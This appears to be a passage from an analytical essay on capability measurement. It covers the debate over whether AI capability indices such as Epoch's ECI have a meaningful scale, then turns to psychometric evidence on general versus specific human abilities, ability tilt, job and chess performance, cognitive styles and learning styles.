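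The indices sometimes rank models differently. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, but Epoch gives Astra a 72% chance of being the more capable model. Epoch can state such probabilities because it has switched to a Bayesian version of its statistical model. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) introduces this version as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and compare AI models directly. A 72% chance and a one-point gap are both close to a tie, and neither helps a buyer much in judging which model is better at a particular job.

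### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the steps on the scale come from the curve the researchers chose, so the data cannot show that equal steps are equal gains in ability.

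On the logistic curve, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark takes the same rise in capability as going from 50% to 67%. This follows from the shape of the curve, though it may be right, since the last few questions are often the hardest. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On that line, going from 50% to 67% takes seventeen times as large a rise in capability as going from 98% to 99%. The two versions predicted held-out scores about equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the curve and 0.868 for the line, so the scores give no good reason to prefer one version's estimates of these rises to the other's.

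The choice of scale greatly affects how large a step in progress appears. METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, the step between them was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. But when Epoch launched its index, it found that a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points. At that rate, the same step is 6 to 7 points, or about half a year of recent progress.

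IQ has the same problem. Test publishers fit scores to a bell curve, which makes the gap from 85 to 100 equal to the gap from 130 to 145 by definition. Nobody has shown that the two gaps represent equal differences in intelligence.

Even a measure with natural units can miss much of the progress between AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity has a clear mathematical definition, but thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. It captures only the first stage of training, and most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages.

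The objection matters much less for predictions about particular fields. Stretching the scale in some places and squeezing it in others doesn't change the order of the AI models, and it doesn't change any predicted score provided the benchmarks' curves are redrawn to match. Equal steps are necessary for claiming that progress has doubled in speed, but not for predicting which AI model is likely to do better on legal questions or what score to expect on a familiar benchmark.

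### Using an index to look for acceleration

That claim has become important because AI models now help develop their successors, and a sudden rise in an index might be an early sign that this is speeding up progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

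Ho and colleagues tested how well such a method detects accelerations by running it on simulated data. When they doubled the speed of progress, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. When they made no change, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate. In the real data, they found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in spring 2024.

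*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* offers another explanation for the 2024 acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Steady progress could then look like acceleration because the tests had shifted towards the newest models' strengths. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration, but METR also joined easier tasks to harder ones, so its data may have the same problem. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, which seems right. Reasoning models were a real technical change, and both explanations could be partly true.

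Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above the trend too. Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

Anthropic has its own version of the index. In April, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed an "Anthropic ECI", or AECI, with scores for ten models and Claude Mythos Preview in first place at 159.2. Ten scores are very few for detecting a change of pace, whereas the synthetic data that Ho and colleagues used had around 600 models.

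A capability index also might not show how much AI has sped up research. METR has estimated that AI makes Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Thezvi cites this estimate to dispute Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached one of the company's risk thresholds for autonomy. Anthropic stated that conclusion in the model's system card, the safety report published with a new model. If each further point on an index takes more research than the last, researchers could work twice as fast while the index kept rising at the same rate.

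## The case that abilities are specialised

The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives an AI model the same capability in every subject. Louis Leon Thurstone, an American psychologist who developed much of modern factor analysis, thought a single number described people badly. For *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), he gave 56 tests to 240 students and concluded that the tests drew on several distinct abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. If he was right, a person's scores on the separate abilities are the basic result of testing, and averaging them loses information about where that person is strong or weak.

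Thurstone and Spearman disagreed mainly about how to analyse the correlations. Spearman looked for what all the tests had in common, while Thurstone looked for a set of factors such that each test depended on as few of them as possible, which he called simple structure.

Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. Two explanations fit these correlations. In one, every test has a loading of 0.55 on g and 0.55 on a verbal or spatial factor unrelated to g. Two tests of the same kind then correlate at 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.6, and a verbal and a spatial test at 0.55² = 0.3. In the other, there is no g. Each test has a loading of 0.77 on verbal or spatial ability, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. Two tests of the same kind then correlate at 0.77² = 0.6, and a verbal and a spatial test at 0.77 × 0.5 × 0.77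 = 0.3.

Both explanations fit these correlations perfectly, so the correlations can't show which is right. The second is also compatible with g. If verbal and spatial ability correlate at 0.5, a researcher can analyse the abilities as though they were tests and find a general factor on which each has a loading of 0.71. Thurstone himself came to accept a general factor of this kind.

### A hierarchy that both sides can cite

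The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed 461 datasets and in 1993 proposed a three-level hierarchy, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had proposed similar broad abilities but put no general factor above them. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model merges the two schemes, and most researchers who use it keep Carroll's general factor.

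Nye and colleagues combined results from earlier studies to estimate how closely tests of general ability correlate with the middle level, whose abilities they call "narrow":

| Specific ability | What it covers | Correlation with general tests | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative knowledge | Learned mathematics | 0.85 | 72% |
| Reading and writing | Learned literacy skills | 0.75 | 56% |
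| Fluid reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0.72 | 52% |
| Visual processing | Forming and transforming mental images | 0.53 | 28% |
| Processing speed | Doing easy, practised tasks quickly | 0.53 | 28% |
| General knowledge | Mastery of specialised subjects | 0.52 | 27% |
| Auditory processing | Interpreting sounds, including in noise | 0.38 | 14% |

Every correlation is positive and several are very high, which favours g, but a critic can point out that the general score does not explain 86% of the variation in auditory processing. Someone two standard deviations above average on a general test is predicted to be 1.7 standard deviations above average in quantitative knowledge but only 0.8 above average in auditory processing.

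Both describe the hierarchy correctly. It organises the correlations among tests but does not show how much each level matters for a career. To find that out, researchers have to test people and then see what they go on to do.

### Ability tilt among very able children

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has studied unusually able American children for decades. They took the SAT, a university entrance exam normally meant for 17-year-olds, before they turned 13, because the usual tests for 12-year-olds are too easy to separate the able from the exceptionally able. On the SAT, the scores of children in the top 1% for their age are about as spread out as those of ordinary university applicants.

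Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, followed up 2,409 of these children (1,569 of them male) at least 25 years after the test. He worked with David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who ran the study. Surveys at about age 33 had covered degrees and jobs. Park then searched university websites for academic posts, Google for patents, and Amazon for novels, plays and other literary books.

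For each child, he calculated ability level (the mathematical score plus the verbal score) and ability tilt (the mathematical score minus the verbal score). Level and tilt were almost unrelated in this group, with a correlation of 0.02. He then compared people who had succeeded in the humanities with those who had succeeded in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

| Achievement | Mathematics at 12 | Verbal at 12 | Level | Tilt |
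|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM degree below doctorate | 575 | 450 | 1025 | +125 |
| Humanities degree below doctorate | 551 | 497 | 1048 | +54 |
| STEM doctorate | 642 | 499 | 1141 | +143 |
| Humanities doctorate | 553 | 572 | 1125 | −19 |
| STEM post, top-50 university | 697 | 534 | 1231 | +163 |
| Humanities post, top-50 university | 591 | 557 | 1148 | +34 |
| Patent | 626 | 471 | 1097 | +155 |
| Literary publication | 561 | 567 | 1128 | −6 |

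At every stage, the STEM and humanities groups differed in tilt but not significantly in level. The gap in tilt was 0.63 standard deviations between the two groups with doctorates and 1.67 between patent holders and literary authors. If tilt follows a bell curve in each group, there is an 88% chance that a randomly chosen patent holder had a stronger mathematical tilt at age 12 than a randomly chosen author.

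Suppose someone in the study went on to either get a patent or become an author, and we have no other reason to favour either outcome. Their overall level of ability would hardly help us guess which it was, but their tilt would. The chance that they got a patent is 80% if their tilt at 12 was typical of the patent holders, and 20% if it was typical of the authors.

However, tilt is relative, and the future humanities academics at top universities didn't go into the humanities because they were bad at mathematics. At age 12, they scored 591 in mathematics, compared with 575 for the people who finished with a bachelor's or master's degree in STEM.

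The humanities results come from few people. Park counts 34 humanities doctorates, and his percentages imply about 37 literary authors and 20 humanities academics. He left out biology, medicine, business and the social sciences, so he compared fields where tilt should matter most. Boys also had a stronger mathematical tilt than girls, and 10.6% of the males later held patents, against 1.3% of the females. If women had fewer patents for other reasons, such as unequal opportunities at work, the comparison makes tilt look more important than it was.

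### What ordinary selection tests leave out

Mathematical and verbal scores are a poor guide to how well someone can imagine an object from another side. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2009), in *Spatial Ability for STEM Domains*, examined about 400,000 American high-school students followed for at least 11 years. Those who later earned advanced degrees or worked in STEM tended to have had strong spatial ability as adolescents. Wai and colleagues found the same pattern in studies from before 1957 and in recent data on postgraduate applicants and precocious children. Lubinski (2010) notes that later studies supported many of the conclusions of a 1957 report on exceptional engineers and physical scientists. Engineering changed a great deal in those fifty years, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on one generation's schools or tools.

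Spatial ability also doesn't neatly separate the sciences from the humanities. In *Utility of Predicting Group Membership and the Role of Spatial Visualization*, Humphreys, Lubinski and Yao (1993) used two composite scores, one spatial and mathematical and the other verbal and mathematical, to predict which educational and occupational groups students would join. Spatial visualisation was important for becoming an engineer, a physical scientist or an artist. Park's measure of tilt would not show this, because he counted art among the humanities and had no spatial scores.

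Programmes for gifted children overlook many students with high spatial ability. According to Webb, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), talent searches that rely on the SAT miss more than half of the top 1% in spatial ability. This isn't surprising even if spatial and mathematical ability are closely related. If scores on the two correlated at 0.8, a search for the top 1% in mathematics would still miss about 60% of the top 1% in spatial ability.

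But a spatial test is only worth adding if it improves the forecast from the other scores. Vanderbilt University's *Early spatial reasoning predicts later creativity and innovation* (2013) describes research in which spatial ability at 13 did improve the prediction of later creative and scholarly work, especially in STEM. Lubinski and Kell (2018) argue that forecasters should use mathematical, verbal and spatial scores together, because the meaning of each depends on the other two. For example, a spatial score of +1 is a relative strength for a child whose other scores are 0, but a relative weakness if they are +2.

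The main weakness of this evidence is that it all comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Lubinski wrote or co-wrote nearly every study here, and more than one of them uses the same 400,000 students. The studies also only observe what people chose. A child who enjoys building things may get better at spatial tests and choose engineering for that same reason, and interests do help predict careers even when ability scores are known. The studies therefore don't establish that training children in spatial reasoning would produce more engineers. This is less of a problem for forecasting careers, which only requires the connection to persist.

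### Specific abilities at work

The older studies found that "not much more than g" predicts job performance. Nye and colleagues argue that those studies were very unlikely to find anything else. All but two of the tests in the US armed-services battery have loadings above 0.79 on its general factor, and a test that mostly measures the general factor can't add much to the general score. The older studies also measured g by the first principal component, which includes part of what is specific to each test.

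Nye and colleagues therefore collected data on a wider range of abilities. They found 164 studies of workers and trainees, with data gathered since 1990 and 896 correlations between ability and performance. Only six of the eleven specific abilities in the CHC model had enough performance data for their main analysis. These were the abilities in the table above, except auditory processing. They corrected for range restriction, but their average ratio of 0.89 meant a much smaller correction than the 0.67 that Sackett and colleagues criticised.

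General tests correlated at 0.23 with supervisors' ratings of how well people did their main tasks, almost the same as the 0.22 that *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* reports for overall job performance. The correlation with objective measures, such as sales, was higher, at 0.37. Several specific abilities had stronger correlations than the general tests. Processing speed, for example, correlated at 0.31 with ratings and 0.45 with objective measures.

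Adding the six specific abilities to the general tests, as in the older studies, raised the share of variance explained from 4% to 20% for task performance and from 12% to 45% for training. The correlation rose by 0.26 for tasks and 0.33 for training, compared with about 0.02 in the older study of Air Force jobs.

Much of that increase has little to do with keeping the abilities separate, though. The correlations and regression weights that Nye and colleagues publish make it possible to calculate two further predictions, which fill the middle rows of this table:

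| Predictor | Correlation with task performance | Correlation with training performance |
|---|---|---|
| General tests | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Plain total of the six specific scores | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Best-weighted combination of the six | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| General tests and the six together | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A plain total of six different ability scores is itself a general-intelligence score. Replacing the general tests with this total produces about half the gain for tasks and more than half for training. Giving each ability its own weight adds a further 0.06 or 0.07, which is still about three times the older figure but a smaller change than a jump from 12% to 45% suggests.

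The rest of the gain comes from an odd negative weight that the full equation gives the general tests. If two trainees have the same six specific scores, the one with the higher general score gets the lower forecast. Employers should not rely on this pattern, which Nye and colleagues attribute to overlap between the predictors. When they used a technique designed for overlapping predictors, the negative weight almost disappeared.

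Nye and colleagues also estimated g as whatever the six abilities had in common, which is closer to the CHC model. On its own, this g had a coefficient of 0.57 for training performance, which implies that it explained about 32% of the variance. Adding the specific abilities raised that figure to 37%, so the correlation rose only from 0.57 to 0.61, but the coefficient for g fell to 0.07. They stress that fall, as a critic of g would, whereas a defender would cite the small rise in accuracy. Because g is what the six abilities share, a regression that includes all of them can attribute most of g's predictive power to the abilities.

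Another result makes the study weaker evidence for specialisation. If specific abilities matter because different jobs need different ones, each should predict performance better in jobs that need it. Nye and colleagues compared the abilities with the three most important requirements listed for each job and found no such effect. They suggest that overall task performance may be too broad a measure to reveal one. The comparison left out visual processing, the ability closest to what the spatial studies measured, because the studies gave too little information about the jobs.

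General knowledge was also among the best predictors of job performance. Despite its name, this ability means mastery of specialised subjects, so it may partly measure what somebody has already learned for the job. It is useful to an employer but weak evidence for a separate aptitude. The data also combine different studies, with one set supplying the correlation between two abilities and another supplying their correlations with performance. Only 15 studies measured processing speed. A large study that gave the same workers every test would be much more convincing.

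### Chess and practice

A tournament chess player's Elo rating, which is based on results against other rated players, is a better measure of performance than a supervisor's opinion. A rating above 2000 usually counts as expert. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that long, deliberate practice largely explains who becomes an expert, and that IQ is unrelated to expert performance in chess, music, sport and medicine.

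Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies of 1,779 people to test this.

| Ability | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Numerical ability | 0.35 |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 |
| Fluid reasoning | 0.24 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 |
| Vocabulary and general information | 0.22 |
| Verbal ability | 0.19 |
| Visuospatial ability | 0.13 |
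| Full IQ | 0.10 |

The rows overlap because Burgoyne and colleagues grouped the same tests both by the kind of thinking they require and by their content. The low result for IQ comes from only six correlations, one of which was −0.51, among elite young players. Without that group, the result rises to 0.24.

Numerical tests predicted chess skill much better than visuospatial tests did, even though chess might seem to depend on picturing positions. Anyone forecasting from an ability profile should therefore measure which abilities matter in a field rather than guess from what the task looks like.

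Fluid reasoning also correlated less strongly with chess skill among ranked players (0.14) than unranked players (0.32), and among adults (0.11) than young players (0.32). Ericsson had predicted something like this, because he thought an expert's acquired knowledge gradually makes general ability unnecessary.

Part of the drop is due to range restriction, because ratings in the ranked groups had a standard deviation of 148 instead of the usual 200. Correcting for that raises the correlation only from 0.14 to about 0.19, so there must be other causes. Age is one possibility, because all the adults in the analysis were ranked and most of the young people weren't. The measure of skill also differed, since nearly all the unranked players took a test of chess problems, while the ranked players had tournament ratings. Burgoyne and colleagues accept that their data can't separate these causes.

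Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016) announced that the findings refute theories that explain expertise by training alone. The findings count against the claim that ability is irrelevant, but on average each broad ability accounted for only about 6% of the differences in chess skill. A correlation of 0.24 means that, of two players, the one who scores higher on the ability test is the better chess player only 58% of the time. Across many fields, practice accounts for a sizeable share of the differences in skill, but less than half.

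Starting age may also matter. In one study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, players who started by age 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, compared with 2% for later starters. Ability and an early start could work together if quick learners enjoy the game more and keep practising. However, the early starters also had more years to improve.

Whether practice can replace ability probably depends on the task. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that experience might let a chess player rely less on reasoning, but may not do the same for a musician sight-reading an unfamiliar piece. In ordinary jobs, the correlation between general ability and performance doesn't seem to shrink as workers gain experience.

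### How well, or in which field

Defenders of the general score can accept nearly all of this and reply that specific abilities add to the general score but do not replace it. The precocious children are good evidence for this view. Everyone in Park's study was in the top 1%, yet those who went on to a doctorate, an academic post, a patent or a literary publication had a higher ability level at 12 than the other participants, by 0.68 to 1.09 standard deviations. Park concludes that level helps predict how much people achieve, while tilt helps predict the domain they achieve it in.

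Both can be true at once for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose that these equations forecast success, with everything in standard deviations and no correlation between level and tilt:

success in science = 0.5 × level + 0.2 × tilt

success in the humanities = 0.5 × level − 0.2 × tilt

Level alone correlates with success in science at 0.50, and adding tilt raises the correlation only to √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54. But someone choosing between the two fields should compare the forecasts for each. Level cancels out of that comparison, leaving a difference of 0.4 × tilt.

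For example, Clara has a level of +2 and a tilt of −1, and David has a level of +1 and a tilt of +1. Clara's forecast is +0.8 in science and +1.2 in the humanities. David's is +0.7 in science and +0.3 in the humanities. A careers adviser who looked only at these forecasts would send Clara to the humanities and David to science, but a laboratory choosing between them would hire Clara because her science forecast is higher.

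Employers also see people only after they have chosen a field, which makes specific abilities look less important than they are. Humphreys and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test how well scores predict both which group people join and how well they perform in it. If everyone in the example with a positive tilt became a scientist and everyone else went into the humanities, tilt would vary much less among scientists, with a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1. A researcher who studied only scientists would find that adding tilt to level raised the correlation with success from 0.51 to 0.52, even though tilt alone had decided who became a scientist.

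## Whether differences in cognitive style matter beyond ability

Some psychologists go further than ability tilt and claim that two people with equal scores may succeed at different things because they think differently. For example, two drivers may always reach their hotel on time, one by following remembered landmarks and the other by picturing a map. They would score the same on a test of punctuality, but if roadworks block the usual route, the driver who pictures a map will probably find a detour sooner.

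A cognitive style is a person's habitual way of taking in and processing information, as distinct from how well they do it. Few people doubt that such habits exist, but there is disagreement over whether knowing a person's style improves a prediction that already uses their ability scores.

### How to tell a style from an ability

It is better to be at the high end of an ability than the low end, but neither end of a style should be better overall. Witkin and Goodenough (1977), in *Field Dependence Revisited*, describe a style that is neutral in value because the qualities at each end are useful in some circumstances. *The Matter of Style* therefore discusses measuring a style by contrasting people's performance on tests of its opposite ends.

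Suppose people with style A average 60 on one task and 50 on another, while people with style B average 50 and 60. Each group scores higher on one task, so each style could be an advantage for some tasks. If people with style B average 50 and 48 instead, people with style A are better at both tasks.

Not all researchers accept that a style must be value-free, with neither end better overall. Zhang and Sternberg list the issue among the field's three major controversies. But if people at one end of a style do better at every task, it is hard to see how the style differs from an ability.

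A reversal is also not enough to show that style matters beyond ability, because differences in ability can produce one. We would expect a reversal between Ana, who has a strong verbal score, and Ben, who has a strong spatial score, even if style had no effect. A researcher has to compare people whose relevant ability scores are equal, or test whether adding style improves a forecast that already includes those scores.

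### Field dependence

The psychologist Herman Witkin proposed the most heavily studied cognitive style, field dependence, which is how strongly a person's surroundings affect their perception. In his Rod-and-Frame Test, a person sits in the dark facing a glowing rod inside a tilted glowing frame and tries to set the rod upright. In his Embedded Figures Test, they look for a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, and Witkin took this as a sign of a broad style. He expected field-independent people, who can ignore the surroundings, to suit mathematics, science and engineering. He and Goodenough credited field-dependent people with stronger social skills.

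Researchers had published more than 3,000 studies of field dependence by 1980. Witkin's two tests measure only one end of this supposed style, since they class people as field-dependent for doing badly. The case for calling it a style depends on field-dependent people being better at something else, and the evidence for that is weak. McKenna (1983), in *Field dependence and personality*, found that the tests correlated weakly and inconsistently with measures of personality but substantially and consistently with measures of ability. He concluded that they are better regarded as ability tests.

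MacLeod, Jackson and Palmer (1986), in *On the Relation between Spatial Ability and Field Dependence*, examined whether Witkin's tests of field dependence measure spatial ability. They gave 60 Toronto students both of Witkin's tests and two spatial tests, one of fitting and folding shapes and one of copying patterns with blocks. Scores on different tests had a median correlation of 0.48. They estimated that, without random error or anything peculiar to a single test, the correlation between field dependence and spatial ability would be 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but an estimate can by chance. A model with the correlation fixed at 1 fitted the data about as well as the one that produced this estimate, while a model with it fixed at 0.8 fitted significantly worse.

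Sixty students at one university are a small sample for such a strong conclusion. The researchers also chose them to cover the whole range of spatial ability evenly, which may have raised the correlations a little. Still, anyone who wants to treat field dependence as separate from spatial ability now has to show that the two differ.

The Embedded Figures Test is also related to reasoning. Huygelier (2018), in *The Leuven Embedded Figures Test (L-EFT)*, cites a summary by McKenna in which versions of the test correlated with Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid reasoning. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.56. In Huygelier's own results, matrix scores did not significantly predict performance among 132 students who took a new computerised version. Among another 167, however, who took both the new version and Witkin's, higher matrix scores went with better performance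 on both.

A correlation of 0.56 means that matrix scores account for 31% of the variation, so a cognitive style could account for some of the rest. But Huygelier found that the new version agreed poorly with other tests of whether people attend to details or to the whole. When students repeated the new version after three months, their scores correlated at only 0.46 with their first ones, which is low for a lasting habit of mind.

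### Picturing objects and picturing relations

A distinction between two kinds of mental imagery is better supported. Psychologists used to divide people into visualisers, who think in pictures, and verbalisers, who think in words. This division predicted very little, because people who said they used pictures were no better at visual tasks.

Maria Kozhevnikov, Stephen Kosslyn and Jennifer Shephard (2005) suspected that there were two kinds of visualiser. They had 162 people solve mathematical problems and report their methods. The participants also took a paper-folding test, in which they imagined unfolding a punched sheet, and rated how vividly they could picture scenes such as a sunrise. Visualisers and verbalisers did about equally well at paper folding. But visualisers who were poor at paper folding reported more vivid images than those who were good at it.

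The researchers called the first group object visualisers and the second spatial visualisers. In a follow-up with 51 of the participants, object visualisers were better at judging whether a remembered drawing was symmetrical, and spatial visualisers were better at judging whether it contained a particular junction of lines. A difference in style requires this kind of reversal, where each group is better at a different task.

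They also compared people who used imagery in their work:

| | 10 visual artists | 14 physicists and engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Paper folding (out of 10) | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Judging from memory which of two things has the finer texture (out of 20) | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| Read a graph of position against time as a literal picture | 8 | 0 |

The scientists led by about 1.0 standard deviation on paper folding, and the artists by about 0.6 on texture. The groups are very small, and the researchers chose the members partly by interviewing them about how they used imagery. Scientists also read graphs as part of their work. However, Borst and Kosslyn (2010) report that scientists also tended to score higher for spatial imagery, and artists for object imagery, on a later questionnaire. They caution that such questionnaires don't measure imagery ability directly.

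*Spatial and Object Visualization Cognitive Styles* describes a much larger check, with 3,839 people online and 196 of them in the laboratory. Science students preferred spatial imagery, while humanities students preferred object imagery. In the laboratory, spatial visualisers did better at mental rotation and navigating a virtual maze, and object visualisers did better at recognising difficult pictures.

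In the large sample, preferences for the two kinds of imagery were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, which casts doubt on the original account's claim that people good at one kind are usually poor at the other. However, *Trade-off in object versus spatial visualization abilities* (2010) cites studies in which the corresponding abilities had correlations of −0.30 to −0.44, so there may be a trade-off in ability that preferences don't reflect.

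All this is good evidence that a single score for "visual thinking" would be misleading, but much weaker evidence that style matters beyond ability. The researchers used paper folding, a standard test of spatial ability, to decide who counted as a spatial visualiser, so it is no surprise that those people were also good at mental rotation. The purest measure of habit in the 2005 study was how often people said they had used pictures to solve the problems. It correlated at 0.03 with paper folding and 0.09 with vividness, and even the larger correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

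The difference between object and spatial visualisers could still distort a general-intelligence score. Object visualisers, who think in detailed pictures, did about as well as spatial visualisers on a verbal intelligence test. But on the more analytical half of Raven's matrices, they solved an average of 3.2 problems out of 17, while spatial visualisers solved 10.3. Each group had only 10 or 11 people, but if the true gap is close to that large, a score based on matrices alone would badly underrate object visualisers.

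### People without mental images

People with aphantasia have little or no ability to form mental pictures. Zeman, Milton and colleagues (2020), in *Phantasia*, analysed questionnaires from 2,000 of them and from 200 people with exceptionally vivid imagery. Aphantasia was associated with scientific and mathematical occupations, and vivid imagery with creative professions. But the participants had contacted the researchers themselves, and scientists who read about aphantasia may be more likely to do so than people with the condition in other jobs.

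In *Quantifying Aphantasia through Drawing* (2021), Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues asked people to draw photographs of rooms from memory. Those with aphantasia remembered fewer objects and used less colour, but they placed the objects as accurately as other participants and made fewer mistakes overall. A lack of mental pictures is therefore a disadvantage and perhaps also an advantage within the same task, which makes it closer to a true cognitive style than anything in the research on field dependence. It is still unclear whether aphantasia affects how far someone gets in a career.

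### What mathematicians report

Henri Poincaré gave some of the best-known examples of people who thought differently but achieved at the same level. In *The Value of Science* (1905), he divided mathematicians into logical minds, who advance step by step, and intuitive minds, who make quick but sometimes insecure progress. He pointed to Karl Weierstrass, who built the theory of functions out of series and whose books contained no figures, and Bernhard Riemann, who brought geometry into the same theory. Since both worked on the same subject, it can't explain the difference between them. Poincaré thought mathematics needed both kinds of mind.

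Jacques Hadamard asked mathematicians how they thought and reported their answers in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). Nearly all he asked in America said that they thought in vague images and avoided both words and algebraic signs. The exceptions included George Pólya, who relied on words, and George Birkhoff, who pictured algebraic symbols. When Hadamard went through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, he pictured the known primes as a confused mass and their product as a point some way off.

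These reports show that people can reach the top of mathematics with very different experiences of thinking, but they can't show that the images contribute to the reasoning. Hadamard felt that he needed to picture a mass and a distant point to keep the whole of Euclid's argument in mind, but those images do not contain the argument. He also had no comparison group, so mediocre mathematicians may see the same vague shapes.

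People can be wrong about where their ideas come from, too. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually brushed against one cord and set it swinging. Most then soon solved the problem by turning a cord into a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea came from an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

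### Learning styles

The idea of learning styles, which is popular in schools, is that pupils learn more when the teaching matches their preferred way of learning, for instance pictures for visual learners. People could have real cognitive styles even if this is false.

In *Learning Styles: Concepts and Evidence*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) described the experiment needed to show that people learn better when teaching matches their learning style. Researchers should sort learners by style, assign them at random to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The results support the claim only if the method that works best for one group is not the best for another. They found very few studies with this design, and several of those contradicted the claim.

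Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal (2015) later ran such a trial with adults who either listened to passages from a book or read them. Matching the format to a person's preference did not significantly affect how much they understood, either immediately or two weeks later.

*Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024), a meta-analysis of 21 studies, was slightly more favourable. Learners with matched teaching did 0.31 standard deviations better on average, but only 26% of the outcomes showed the reversal that the claim requires.

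Matching can show an average benefit even when the same format is best for everyone. Suppose that pictures raise visual learners' marks by 10 points and verbal learners' marks by 2. Matching then raises the visual learners' marks by 10 points and lowers the verbal learners' marks by 2, for an average benefit of 4 across the two groups. But the teacher should show everyone the pictures, since both groups do better with them. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger also judged many of the studies to be low quality and did not recommend adopting matching widely.

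### Habit and flexibility

Kozhevnikov and Kosslyn later reviewed the field with Carol Evans in *Cognitive Style as Environmentally Sensitive Individual Differences in Cognition* (2014). They describe styles as patterns of adaptation that develop from innate predispositions as a person meets the demands of their surroundings. If that is right, an engineer's spatial habits may be partly a result of doing engineering. *Bridging Cognition and Personality in Education* describes how style and ability shape each other's development, which makes them hard to separate.

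According to the National University of Singapore's (2020) summary of the review, Kozhevnikov recommends teaching students to choose the most appropriate style for a situation and to switch when necessary. Witkin and Goodenough had already distinguished people who are fixed in one style from "mobile" people who have access to both. The recommendation is sensible, but it weakens the case for separating style from ability, because more flexibility is better than less, as with any other ability.

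The object-spatial distinction therefore seems most useful as a reason to add a test of each kind of imagery to an ability profile. There is little good evidence that a person's habitual style helps predict success beyond what those scores already predict, perhaps partly because so few studies have checked.

Habits can still matter when a new task rules out a person's usual method. In the 2005 study, verbalisers were as accurate as spatial visualisers at mental rotation but took significantly longer, perhaps because they reasoned through the problems without mentally rotating anything. An employer who looked only at accuracy would rate the two groups equally, but the verbalisers might then fall behind in a job that required quick decisions. The employer could have found the difference with a timed test, without any theory of style.

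## Why the best in a field need not have the highest general score

A popular objection to IQ is that it has never identified a genius in advance. *IQ and Magnus Carlsen, Leo Messi and the Decathlon* (ragintumbleweed, 2017), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument by comparison with sport. Barcelona recruited Lionel Messi as a boy and he became the world's best footballer, but in a century of testing nobody has used an IQ score to predict an Einstein or a Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion.

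The post argues that IQ is more like a decathlon total than like height, because it sums up several abilities. It also argues that the best people in a field owe their success to an extraordinary talent in one part of intelligence, or even in a narrower ability within it. Messi would probably do well in a decathlon overall, but badly in the shot put. Similarly, some of Carlsen's rivals may have higher IQs and greater all-round ability than he does. The post accepts that IQ correlates strongly with achievement, but argues that it cannot explain or predict performance at the very top.

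The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that we should expect this mismatch whatever intelligence is. Unless IQ and chess skill correlate perfectly, the best player in a large enough group usually won't have the highest IQ. Height is a real physical trait that helps in basketball, yet the best professional player isn't the tallest. A champion's IQ therefore can't show whether IQ measures a real trait or just adds up separate abilities.

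Gwern is right that the best person in a field need not have the highest general score, but he exaggerates the size of the effect. In his example, a billion people are ranked on two traits that correlate at 0.99, and whoever comes first on one could be hundreds of thousands of places down on the other. If the traits follow bell curves, that person would almost certainly still be in the top ten on the second trait. A fall of a million places would be typical if the correlation were about 0.5.

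### Why the top ranks separate

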